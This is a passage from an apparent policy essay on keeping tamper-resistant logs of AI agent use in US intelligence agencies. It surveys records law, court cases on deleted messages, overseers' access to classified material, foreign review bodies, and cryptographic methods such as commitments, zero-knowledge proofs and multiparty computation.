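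A good set of five shareholders for Reed's agency would be its inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the surveillance court, the Senate intelligence committee and the minority members of the House intelligence committee. If one party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, the president and an allied Senate majority would have two shares between them, which is too few to open the log or to block it. If the National Archives replaced the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term, and the full House committee replaced its minority members, four of the five shareholders might follow the same leader.

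Whoever creates the key could still defeat the scheme by keeping a copy, so the holders should generate it jointly, without the whole key ever existing in one place. They can then publish a matching public key that encrypts entries but can't decrypt them. An inquiry into one afternoon also shouldn't expose 25 years of secrets. The software can encrypt each day's log with its own key, then encrypt that key with the joint public key, so that the holders can release a single day's log.

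Encryption also doesn't prevent deletion. Anyone who stores the encrypted files can erase them, and three holders could make the log permanently unreadable by destroying their shares of the key. At least two bodies should therefore store complete copies, and each holder should have to prove every year or so that its share still works. The main drawback is that several more buildings would contain files or key shares that a foreign intelligence service wants, although a thief would need three shares as well as the files to read the log.

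### What happens when records disappear

Congress has not created anything like this. Under section 3106 of title 44, enforcement of the Federal Records Act goes through a chain of officials:

1. The head of an agency must notify the Archivist of any actual, impending or threatened unlawful removal or destruction of records.
2. If someone has unlawfully removed records, the agency head must, with the Archivist's help, start an action through the Attorney General to recover them.
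3. If the agency head doesn't act within a reasonable time, or seems to be involved, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and must tell Congress about the request.

The Attorney General can decline to act. Wilfully destroying federal records is also a crime punishable by up to three years in prison and disqualification from office, but the Attorney General's department decides whether to prosecute.

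The chain is most awkward when the Justice Department itself is accused. In November 2025 Representative Jamie Raskin alleged that the head of the department's "Weaponization Working Group" had used auto-deleting messaging apps for official business. Four days later, the National Archives (2025) wrote to the department's records office about the allegation. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the Archivist's remaining step was to ask the Attorney General to take action over her own department.

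Private parties have tried to enforce records laws themselves, with mixed results. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), concerned records that resemble an AI log. While Henry Kissinger was national security adviser and then secretary of state, his secretaries listened in on his telephone calls and typed up summaries and transcripts. He had the notes moved from his State Department office to a private estate in New York, and in 1976 he donated them to the Library of Congress under an agreement that restricted access.

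The Court held that the State Department had not "withheld" papers that it no longer possessed, so requesters couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act to get them back. It also held that private parties couldn't sue under the records statutes to recover them. An official could therefore defeat a request by moving the records before the request arrived, unless the government chose to sue. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, one of the groups that sued, Kissinger had arranged for the library to seal the transcripts until five years after his death. He died in 2023, so the seal would have lasted until 2028, but he gave copies to the State Department and the National Archives in the early 2000s.

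Later rulings let outsiders sue in a few more situations. *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991) involved a suit to stop the White House from erasing the National Security Council's computer files in the last two weeks of the Reagan administration. Under that decision, outsiders can challenge an agency's record-keeping rules as inadequate, and they can sue an agency head or Archivist who fails to ask for enforcement. They can't sue over an employee's violation of adequate rules. Anna Brandt therefore has no case over the deletion itself if Reed deletes his log against agency policy, but somebody might have a case against the policy if it lets him delete a log that the law protects.

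Intelligence agencies have had to take such suits seriously. In January 1980, Judge Harold Greene ruled that the FBI's records disposal programme violated the statutes that give the Archivist a chance to review the records. Within two weeks, a CIA lawyer had circulated the decision, and the CIA's *Records Management* (1980) memo said it could have some significance for the agency.

The Armstrong litigation continued as *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, in which the appeals court held in 1993 that officials couldn't delete emails simply because they had printed them, since the printouts left out information such as who had received a message and when. By the same logic, an agency shouldn't be able to keep an AI-written summary of a log and discard the log. Judges have rarely ordered the White House to copy records before deleting them, but they did so while this case was pending.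 They let the outgoing administration clear its computers only after it had copied everything, unaltered, to backup tapes, as the American Historical Association reported at the time.

In 1996 the same court ruled that the National Security Council, which advises the president, is not an agency. Its files are therefore presidential records, which a weaker law protects. If a member of the council's staff had asked an AI agent about Brandt, the log would have had less legal protection than one Reed created at an eavesdropping agency.

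### The Signal case

The most public test of the enforcement chain came after March 2025, when senior officials discussed military strikes in Yemen in a Signal group that accidentally included a journalist. Some of the messages were set to delete automatically. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued five agency heads and the National Archives.

In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted only a small part of what American Oversight wanted. He found that the agencies' written policies were probably adequate because they told staff to copy such messages to official systems within 20 days. He also found that the group had not shown that the agency heads' own habits had become agency-wide practice. He saw nothing useful to order for messages already deleted, since American Oversight had itself argued that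 nobody could recover them.

For messages that still existed, however, Boasberg found that the agency heads had probably failed in their duty to notify the Archivist and that the Archivist had probably failed to ask the Attorney General for help. He was willing to order both steps, though he accepted that the Attorney General might then do nothing. The acting Archivist, Marco Rubio, was also secretary of state and a member of the Signal group whose conduct was supposed to be reported to him.

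The parties agreed to end the case, and the court dismissed it on May 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026). The dismissal was "with prejudice", so American Oversight can't bring the same claims again. A separate lawsuit has since revealed 13 more Signal groups. Harper reports that one of them, whose members were Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was set to delete messages every eight hours while Rubio was still acting Archivist. Harper's organisation is not a neutral source, because it is suing the administration in another records case, but the eight-hour setting alone shows that the lawsuit had changed little.

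### Who heads the National Archives

The president appoints the Archivist with the Senate's consent. The statute calls for someone with professional qualifications, chosen without regard to party. A president who removes an Archivist must give Congress the reasons, but the statute doesn't limit what they may be.

Trump fired Archivist Colleen Shogan in 2025 (Reuters, *Marco Rubio steps down as acting head of US National Archives*, 2026). Rubio then held the post for nearly a year. Federal News Network's *Marco Rubio out as acting head of National Archives* (2026) reports that he left because of a legal limit on acting appointments, normally 210 days, and that he first picked an adviser, James Byron, to perform the job's functions. By April 2026, a lawsuit listed Edward Forst as acting Archivist. The Senate confirmed Bradford Wilson on August 7, 2026, according to the National Archives, two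 weeks before the Archives issued its guidance on AI records.

Wilson spent most of his career running academic programmes, including one on American ideals and institutions at Princeton. His official biography lists no earlier job in an archive, and Harper criticised him as unqualified before the vote. How he would act if a cabinet member destroyed records matters more here than his professional training, but it is hard to predict from his background. If he complained, the president would have to tolerate it, and the president can dismiss him.

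The problem predates this administration. As President George H. W. Bush left office in January 1993, the Archivist, Don Wilson, signed an agreement giving Bush exclusive control of his administration's computer records. Wilson soon left to run Bush's presidential centre. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held the agreement unlawful in *American Historical Ass'n v. Peterson* (1995).

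### The dispute over the president's records

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes the official records of the president and the White House staff public property. While in office, the president has sole custody of them. Before destroying any, he must get the Archivist's written views, and if the Archivist thinks Congress might be interested, the president must wait 60 days. He may then destroy them, so even when fully enforced, the act mainly provides a warning.

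On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that Congress had no power to pass the act. In a protest to the White House counsel, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) and colleagues quoted the opinion as calling the law "invalid in its entirety". The day after the opinion, the White House counsel issued new guidance. It told staff to preserve their work in general, but to keep text messages only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. It also encouraged staff to copy any unique information into an email or memo. Judge Bates later observed that staff would then have to keep almost no text messages, because a message's contents would no longer be unique once someone had copied them.

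Historians and watchdog groups sued. On May 20, Bates found that the act was probably constitutional because Congress may both regulate federal property and organise the work of the executive branch. He noted that every president, including Trump in his first term, had complied with it. His preliminary injunction, which took effect on May 26, requires White House staff to obey the act and bars them from relying on the new opinion or guidance. According to CBS News, it binds the chief of staff and the National Security Council, among others.

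The order doesn't bind the president or the vice president, because courts are very reluctant to give a president direct orders. It doesn't bind the Archivist either. The Archives was still preserving the records it held, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia pointed out that the act has no equivalent of section 3106. If someone takes presidential records, the Archivist apparently has no power to try to recover them.

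The administration appealed. Former Archivists, lawmakers and national security veterans filed briefs supporting the injunction in August, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). The appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 16. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) summarised the administration's position as being that papers created in the White House belong to Trump. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that the judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard on where a president's authority over his work documents would end. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, and the losing side may well go to the Supreme Court.

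The president's use of AI shows how large the gap in the injunction is. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, describes a letter that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia sent to Trump in late October. The letter cites press reports that he spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. Raskin and Garcia argue that both his questions and Grok's answers are presidential records. They asked for a closed briefing by November 11 on how the White House retains such material and on the terms of its contracts with AI vendors. Each was the senior Democrat on a committee with a Republican majority, so they could not compel the briefing.

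They seem to be right about the definition. The act covers material in any medium that the president creates or receives in doing his job. But it is harder to enforce. Bates reasoned that many of the president's own records would still be safe because he sends them to aides, who must preserve them. However, a question he types into a chatbot doesn't go to an aide. The government conceded at the hearing that records he makes on a personal device would usually have historical value, that the new guidance doesn't cover them, and that White House systems wouldn't automatically save them. Depending on the account he used, the only copy of those conversations may belong to xAI.

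Reed's agency would still have to follow the Federal Records Act whatever happens on appeal. The Justice Department's opinion distinguishes the president's papers from those of agencies that Congress created. But the dispute shows that a records law can suddenly lose much of its force if the people who must obey it also decide whether it is valid.

### What financial regulators do differently

Stockbrokers have kept records under stricter rules for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires them to preserve business communications for at least three years. From 1997, brokers that kept records electronically had to store them so that nobody could rewrite or erase them. Since 2023 they may instead use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion, identifies who made it,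 and lets an examiner re-create the original.

The rule also deals with brokers that won't cooperate. For many years, a broker that stored records electronically had to give an outside party access to them, and that party had to promise the SEC in writing to supply them if the broker didn't. The 2023 version lets the broker name one of its own senior executives instead. This is cheaper for brokers, but a secret agency would need the older version, because a promise from one of the deputy director's colleagues is much less reliable. Companies that store a broker's records must also agree to let the SEC examine those records. An AI contract with that clause would open the vendor's records to examination, whereas a zero-retention contract would leave none to examine.

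By the end of 2024, US regulators had fined financial firms well over $2 billion for failing to keep records of staff messages. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, because staff had done business over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email and the firm had kept no copies. In September 2022, the SEC announced $1.1 billion in penalties against 16 firms, and the CFTC fined 11 institutions $710 million.

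These cases show evasion as well as enforcement. The firms had compliance departments, written policies and a strong financial reason to obey, yet their staff used private apps for years. At JPMorgan, managers responsible for enforcing the policy broke it themselves. Even an agency that logs its AI systems perfectly should expect people to move some of their conversations about those systems to personal phones.

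Still, the regulators could punish the firms for the missing records without knowing what the messages had said. In the Signal case, deletion helped the defendants because it left the judge with nothing to recover. Fining an agency would only move public money from one part of government to another, so Congress would need a different penalty. It could forbid an agency to use or share any intelligence that lacks a tasking record, and instruct courts to presume that a search with a missing record was unauthorised. Reed would then be barred from using his summary unless the record of how he got it survived.

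### How the MKULTRA files survived

In 1973 Richard Helms, the CIA's director, ordered the destruction of the files on MKULTRA, the agency's mind-control programme. Seven boxes survived because the budget section of the office that had run the programme had sent them to the CIA's retired records centre in 1970 with its own old paperwork. Normally the section would have returned financial records to the project files, and they would have been destroyed with the rest. Stansfield Turner, who was director when the boxes were found in 1977, told the Senate that nobody knew why the section had not followed the usual procedure.

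Most of the contents were vouchers, accounts and payment approvals, with little about what the experimenters had done to people. But they identified 149 subprojects and 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and prisons, and gave the Senate enough to hold new hearings.

The copy survived because the people who carried out the order didn't know about it. For the same reason, the CIA staff who searched for documents for Senate investigators in 1975 missed it. An employee found it only when answering a freedom of information request, by looking through the budget section's holdings. An overseer therefore needs a list of where every copy is and who holds it, stored where the agency can't edit it.

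Accidents of this kind will probably become rarer. Paper bureaucracies scattered duplicates through budget offices, regional stations and desk drawers, and no one person could find them all. An AI-staffed agency may store each document once to save space, and its software can find and delete every remaining copy in seconds. An outside custodian can also become dependent on the agency. The CIA ran the computer system that the Senate Intelligence Committee's investigators used, and it removed documents from that system. The second copy should sit on machines that the outside custodian owns, and the agency's software should be able to add entries but not delete them.

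## Giving overseers access to classified logs

A complete log of AI tasking could be the most sensitive file in a secret agency. If AI agents in every compartment write to one log, the log undoes the separation that compartments exist to provide. Someone who read all of it would learn whom the agency was watching, how it got its information and what it had failed to find out. Agencies have had bad experiences with people who had such broad access. Edward Snowden, who had worked as a systems administrator, left in 2013 with documents about programmes outside his job.

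Splitting the log by compartment would protect those secrets, but it would also hide misconduct that spans several compartments. Suppose an order passes through five compartments, and an inspector has access to 80% of the agency's compartments. If those are chosen at random, the inspector can read the whole chain only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). In practice the agency chooses them, so the odds may be worse when it has something to hide.

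Under the executive order on classified information, the executive branch determines who has a need to know. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally leave decisions about security clearances to the executive. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do, and the agencies hold the files. An overseer with a legal right to see a log may therefore still depend on the executive branch for access.

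### Congress and its auditor

The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and to give them any material on intelligence activities they request. It qualifies these duties with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. An AI tasking log contains little besides such material, so an agency could cite this qualification to withhold it.

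The law lets the president notify even fewer people about covert actions, operations meant to influence events abroad without the United States acknowledging its role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010, the president has had to give written reasons for the limit and tell the other committee members, in general terms, that a restricted notice exists. After 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to the notice or explain why not.

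The Bush administration gave similarly restricted briefings on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, although that was a surveillance programme. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had attended one, told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he felt unable to evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules barred him from consulting anyone who was. A senator given an hour and no staff to review 175 terabytes of AI logs would be in the same position.

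A committee that is refused access can issue a subpoena, withhold money or hold up nominations, but each of these needs a majority. The Senate Intelligence Committee had nine Republicans and eight members who caucus with the Democrats when it voted on its annual bill in May 2026, and an amendment on whistleblowers' legal powers and protections failed by 8 votes to 9, on party lines. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will choose its own committee members. Even a determined committee can lose a dispute over documents, as the Senate found when it studied the CIA's detention programme.

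Section 705 of the same bill is a useful first step. It would make the Director of National Intelligence report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it, so the committees would at least know which logs to ask for. The committee's proposal for compartments is less inventive. The committee says in its report that silos between military and intelligence programmes with special access rules "impede oversight" of activities in space, and it proposes an annual briefing at which officials must make all the relevant compartmented information available. That may work for satellites, but someone investigating Reed would need to follow one search through the log, find something odd and then ask for the next entry, which is hard to do in a briefing.

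The House bill's "audit" provisions concern money. Federal News Network reports that intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, and that only one has obtained a clean audit, according to the bill. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, adds that the bill would prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. Congress could extend that ban to AI logs with a short amendment. Judging by their financial audits, the agencies would probably take years to produce auditable logs, so the requirement should probably start with the systems that can open citizens' data.

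The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has a general right to agency records and can sue to obtain them. However, it can't sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally to withhold information about core intelligence work, such as collection and analysis. Reed's log would fall within that exception.

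GAO is more likely to get access when an intelligence committee requests the audit. In its August report, the Senate intelligence committee directed GAO to audit the intelligence agencies' support for a centre that screens visa applicants, and to brief the committee within 180 days. Forethought proposes giving GAO more capacity to audit government AI, but the access rules would also have to change, or the same exception would apply to the extra auditors. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as head of GAO ended in December 2025, which gives the president and Congress an unusual opportunity to shape the office by choosing his successor.

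### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside the agency and has the broadest right to its records, but agencies have disputed even that. The FBI argued that laws protecting wiretap material, grand jury testimony and credit records let it withhold some of these records from the Justice Department's inspector general. In 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel partly agreed. Congress responded the next year with a law that gives inspectors general access to all of their agencies' records unless a statute expressly restricts access by inspectors general. Without that law, an agency that intercepts calls might have used the same argument to withhold a log containing them.

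The CIA's director can also stop an inquiry openly, by forbidding the agency's inspector general to begin, continue or complete an investigation if this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must send the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days, so they at least learn that there was something to investigate. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power over the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole. A director who takes four months to admit an inspector to a compartment may obstruct an investigation nearly as well without notifying anyone, especially if the log is kept only briefly. A statute could close this gap by treating any delay beyond, say, 14 days as a formal refusal.

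Christopher Fox, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, told a closed meeting in June that the law enforcement powers in the House bill could have exposed past abuses sooner and preserved the evidence. Cabinet-level inspectors general already have these powers. Preserving evidence faster would help when software deletes a log on a fixed date. The powers would be much less useful if the director had stopped the inquiry, and they would not prevent the president from dismissing the inspector general.

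### The surveillance court and the ordinary courts

The chief justice selects the 11 federal judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court approves some surveillance target by target, but under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act it approves general rules once a year. Section 702 let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The court had to check that the agencies' procedures for searching the collected data were constitutional, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains.

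The authority under FISA Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. According to Michigan Public (2026), the law allows collection until the court's latest approval expires, and companies must still hand over data. Three unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) said the approval runs until March 2027. On December 4, the community news site anoni.net reported in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) that Congress was still deciding whether to revive the authority through the annual defence bill, and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. Any renewal would be a natural place to require agencies to send the court their log heads and the tasking records for searches about Americans.

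The court depends mostly on the government to report its own violations. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, said the court could not investigate them itself and had to rely on what the government told it. If Reed's search went unreported, no judge would look for it. A right to query the log directly would make the court much less dependent on the government's reports, although it would need technical staff who could query it.

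Anna Brandt could in theory go to an ordinary court. She would first have to show that the agency had searched for her calls, and the log is the best evidence of that. The government can refuse to produce the log under the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security.

The privilege comes from a 1953 case, *United States v. Reynolds*, in which the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it even though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it contained many details about poor maintenance but little about the secret equipment on board. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Court held that a procedure for judges to review surveillance material in private had not displaced the privilege. Brandt might therefore lose her case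 because the log she needs to win it is secret.

### The privacy board's single member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can demand classified records from any executive agency, though a 2015 law excludes covert action. A district court's *Memorandum Opinion* describes the board's task as analysing counterterrorism policy and reporting on whether it adequately protects privacy and civil liberties. The board would be an obvious reader for an AI log. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that access to classified data has let the board expose violations of section 702.

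The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. Travis LeBlanc, one of those removed, told Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams serves part-time and can issue statements only in her own name. The staff still publish reports under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they issued one that praised section 702 and warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, dismissed it as Williams's report rather than the board's.

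The staff are still critical, however. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct resources. But this doesn't show that the board could win a dispute over access to a classified compartment. An agency head who refused would face one part-time member, whom the president could apparently dismiss the same day.

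LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, sued. Walton, the same judge who had led the surveillance court, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his reasoning that unlimited removal power would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order on July 1, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, and James urged the judges to side with the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

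*Slaughter* makes that harder but may not settle the matter. The June ruling concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which the Supreme Court found to exercise executive power. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's explanation that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", for example by making rules or suing. The privacy board doesn't make rules or sue. It reads government files and writes reports about the government, so LeBlanc and Felten can reasonably argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them.

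The research service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to restrain a president's control of a commission, because the Senate can stop the commission from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. But a quorum rule also lets a president disable a watchdog by dismissing enough members and nominating no replacements. If Congress wants the board to read AI logs, it should let a single remaining member, of either party, exercise the right of access.

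### Overseers who search the systems themselves

American overseers mostly ask for documents and wait. Several other democracies let an oversight body work inside the agency's own systems.

| Body | How it reaches the records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's EOS Committee | Searches the services' archives and computer systems during inspections | The foreign intelligence service may hold back "particularly sensitive" information |
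| The Dutch review committee, CTIVD | Uses its own direct access to the two services' systems | It can give binding orders only about some powers |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Has a legal right to everything except cabinet confidences | Access in practice has varied between agencies |
| Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | Inspects records and systems, while its judicial commissioners review warrants in advance | It has to know that a system exists |

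Norway's committee answers to parliament, and its members and staff can run their own queries. In an inquiry like Reed's, they could look for every search that ran within ten minutes of a refusal, without telling the agency which official they suspected. The committee employs technologists as well as lawyers, because its staff need to know which database to open. The foreign intelligence service may withhold a category of material that includes the identities of its human sources. This exception is narrower than an American agency head's power to stop a whole inquiry, and it shows that a legislature can define the most sensitive material in advance while giving overseers access to the rest of the log.

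The Dutch committee has some power to act as well as access. Under a temporary law that took effect in July 2024, it can examine certain cyber operations and bulk interception while they are under way, and it can order a service to stop an operation and delete the data collected. The service can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Lawmakers gave the committee this role partly because they had relaxed some prior approval requirements. An AI-staffed agency might ask for similar relaxations because its agents work far faster than lawyers can approve requests. The Dutch example suggests that lawmakers should demand in return that overseers be able to examine operations under way and stop them.

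A legal right to information does not guarantee direct access to the system that holds it, as Canada's experience shows. NSIRA's right is about as broad as a statute can make it, and includes material covered by lawyer-client privilege. Yet NSIRA complained in its early annual reports that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's eavesdropping agency, would not give reviewers direct access to its files. Instead, the agency's staff ran the searches and supplied the results. Under this arrangement, reviewers can't easily tell whether a search was complete, and they reveal their suspicions to the agency with every request. An AI assistant that searched the log for them would create the same two problems if the agency ran it.

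British law requires agencies to give the commissioner's inspectors whatever information and help they need, including access to technical systems. It also provides for a Technology Advisory Panel to advise on how changing technology affects surveillance powers. Yet MI5, the domestic security service, stored surveillance data in one computing environment for years without proper controls on copying and deletion. People inside MI5 knew of serious problems, but the service did not tell the commissioner until 2019. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence services ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The inspectors had the right to examine that environment all along but had no reason to. An agency with AI agents should therefore have to give its overseers a current list of every system the agents can reach, and the overseers should check it against the network logs.

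Direct access also leaves the public dependent on what the inspectors are allowed to publish. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's staff could judge the evidence for themselves, but readers have to trust them on much of it. The public would have to trust a cleared inspector's report on a secret agency in the same way.

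### Sealed commitments

Cryptography can reduce the trust required by letting an agency prove certain facts about a log without revealing it. Frankle, Park and colleagues made the most developed proposal in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). They designed it for ordinary criminal investigations, in which American judges secretly order technology companies to hand over customers' data, and suggested that the surveillance court could also use it.

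They start from a complaint by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge. Courts seal surveillance orders temporarily and then forget about them, so the orders stay secret indefinitely. Smith wanted each order to have a public cover sheet with a few harmless details. Frankle and colleagues replace the sheet with a *commitment*, a string of characters that fixes a document's contents without revealing them. In their software it is simply

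commitment = H(document, random string),

where H is a hash function and the random string is 256 bits long. The judge posts the commitment on a public ledger with the date on which the seal expires. On that date the judge releases the document and the random string, and anyone can check them against the commitment.

An agency could do this for every tasking record. In Reed's case, the ledger would show that a record existed at 14:05 and that the seal would end in, say, 2051. If nobody opened the record then, a historian could point to the overdue entry but could not force the agency to open it. If the agency had lost the random string, nobody could open the record.

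A commitment would also have exposed a crime that the paper mentions. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under the proposed system, the phone company would have checked the ledger before complying. It would have found no commitment for the forged orders, because posting one requires a judge's secret signing key.

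### Proving that a rule was followed

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the agency requires a lawyer to approve each phone number before anyone searches for it. The lawyer posts a commitment to the approved number, and the database posts a commitment to the number it searched. The agency then proves that the two commitments contain the same number, without revealing it to the public.

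Frankle and colleagues use a general-purpose proof system for this, but a simpler method shows why such a thing is possible. Write each commitment as

C = g^m × h^r,

where *m* is the phone number, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards from a power to its exponent. If the lawyer's commitment C₁ and the database's commitment C₂ contain the same *m*, dividing one by the other cancels it out and leaves

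C₁ / C₂ = h^d, where d = r₁ − r₂.

The agency now only has to show that it knows *d*:

1. It picks a new random number *k* and sends the overseer h^k.
2. The overseer replies with a random number *e*.
3. The agency answers with z = k + e × d.
4. The overseer checks that h^z = h^k × (C₁ / C₂)^e.

If the phone numbers were different, some power of *g* would be left over in step 4, and the agency could pass only by guessing *e* in advance. The overseer learns nothing about the phone number, because it cancelled out before the exchange began, or about *d*, because *k* hides it.

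Linking a search to one particular approval can reveal too much, such as which lawyer signed and when. The researchers therefore built a second version, which proves that the searched number matches one of up to 1,000 recent approvals without identifying which. Because Reed had no approval, his agency could not have produced either proof for the 14:05 search, and anyone reading the ledger could have seen that the proof was missing.

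Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), had already applied such proofs to the surveillance court, where the rules may be secret. The court commits to its secret ruling, and an agency proves that its recorded actions are consistent with that ruling. The public can check the proof without reading the ruling or knowing what the agency did. This guards against an agency that quietly ignores the court. It doesn't show whether the secret ruling was a sensible reading of the law, which was a large part of the controversy after Snowden. Goldwasser and Park say their scheme could run on the Ethereum blockchain, while Frankle and colleagues went further and measured the performance of their own.

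### Adding up secrets

Overseers may also want totals, such as the number of searches for citizens made without approval. Adding these up normally requires someone with access to every compartment. *Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own figures private.

Suppose that three compartments have 4, 7 and 2 unapproved searches. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each of three overseers:

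| | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment A | 9 | −6 | 1 | 4 |
| Compartment B | −3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Compartment C | 8 | −10 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 14 | −11 | 10 | **13** |

Each overseer announces only the sum of the column it received, and these sums (14, −11 and 10) add up to the total of 13. Even two overseers together cannot work out any compartment's figure. As with the split key, real systems use much larger numbers.

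Frankle and colleagues designed this for the federal courts. Each judge would send one piece to each of the 12 regional appeals courts, whose computers would do the calculation. The judges could then go offline. In a version where all the judges calculated together, the calculation stopped if one of them lost the connection. The system can also count how many judges exceeded a threshold, such as ten orders for Google's data. An overseer could use the same function to count how many compartments had more than ten refused searches, then ask for access to those.

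Totals can leak information if the numbers are small or the agency publishes them too often. If the count rises by one in the week that a known case begins, an outsider can guess that the case caused the increase. Publishing quarterly figures would be safer than publishing weekly ones, and cleared overseers could receive figures more often than the public.

### Measured costs

The researchers ran their tests on a computer with 16 processor cores, using random figures for the totals and short messages for the proofs:

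| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding one figure from each of 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| The same sum for 300 judges without the appeals courts | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Creating one proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 commitments | About a third of a second |

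Threshold counts were much slower, taking tens of minutes for about 250 judges, which is acceptable for a report that comes out twice a year. The timings for the appeals-court version start once those courts have received all the pieces, so they exclude the time spent collecting data from hundreds of offices.

The computing power needed for proofs depends on how many an agency makes. If it ran a million searches for citizens a year and each proof took two minutes, the work would keep about four such computers busy all year, and an overseer could check the results in about four days. But if 10,000 agents each made 1,000 tool calls a day, proving every call would require 10 million proofs a day and nearly 14,000 computers at that speed. Newer hardware and software would lower the number. Even so, it makes more sense to require proofs for the few steps that the law restricts, and ordinary log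 entries for the rest.

### What the proofs cannot show

Like hash trees, proofs cover only what was recorded in the ledger, as Frankle and colleagues acknowledge. Their design therefore relies partly on the participants watching each other. The company can tell the judge if the police send it a different request from the one they recorded, and the police can report the company if it hands over more than the order allows. The researchers admit that this fails when the police and the company collude, in which case they rely on a judge to check the ledger when the evidence reaches a trial.

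Intelligence rarely reaches a trial. In Reed's agency, the search agent and the database also belong to the same organisation, so neither acts as a check on the other. The agency could run a search, post nothing about it, and publish valid proofs about everything else. To restore the check, at least one commitment has to come from outside the agency, for example from the phone company that supplied the calls or a court that approved the target.

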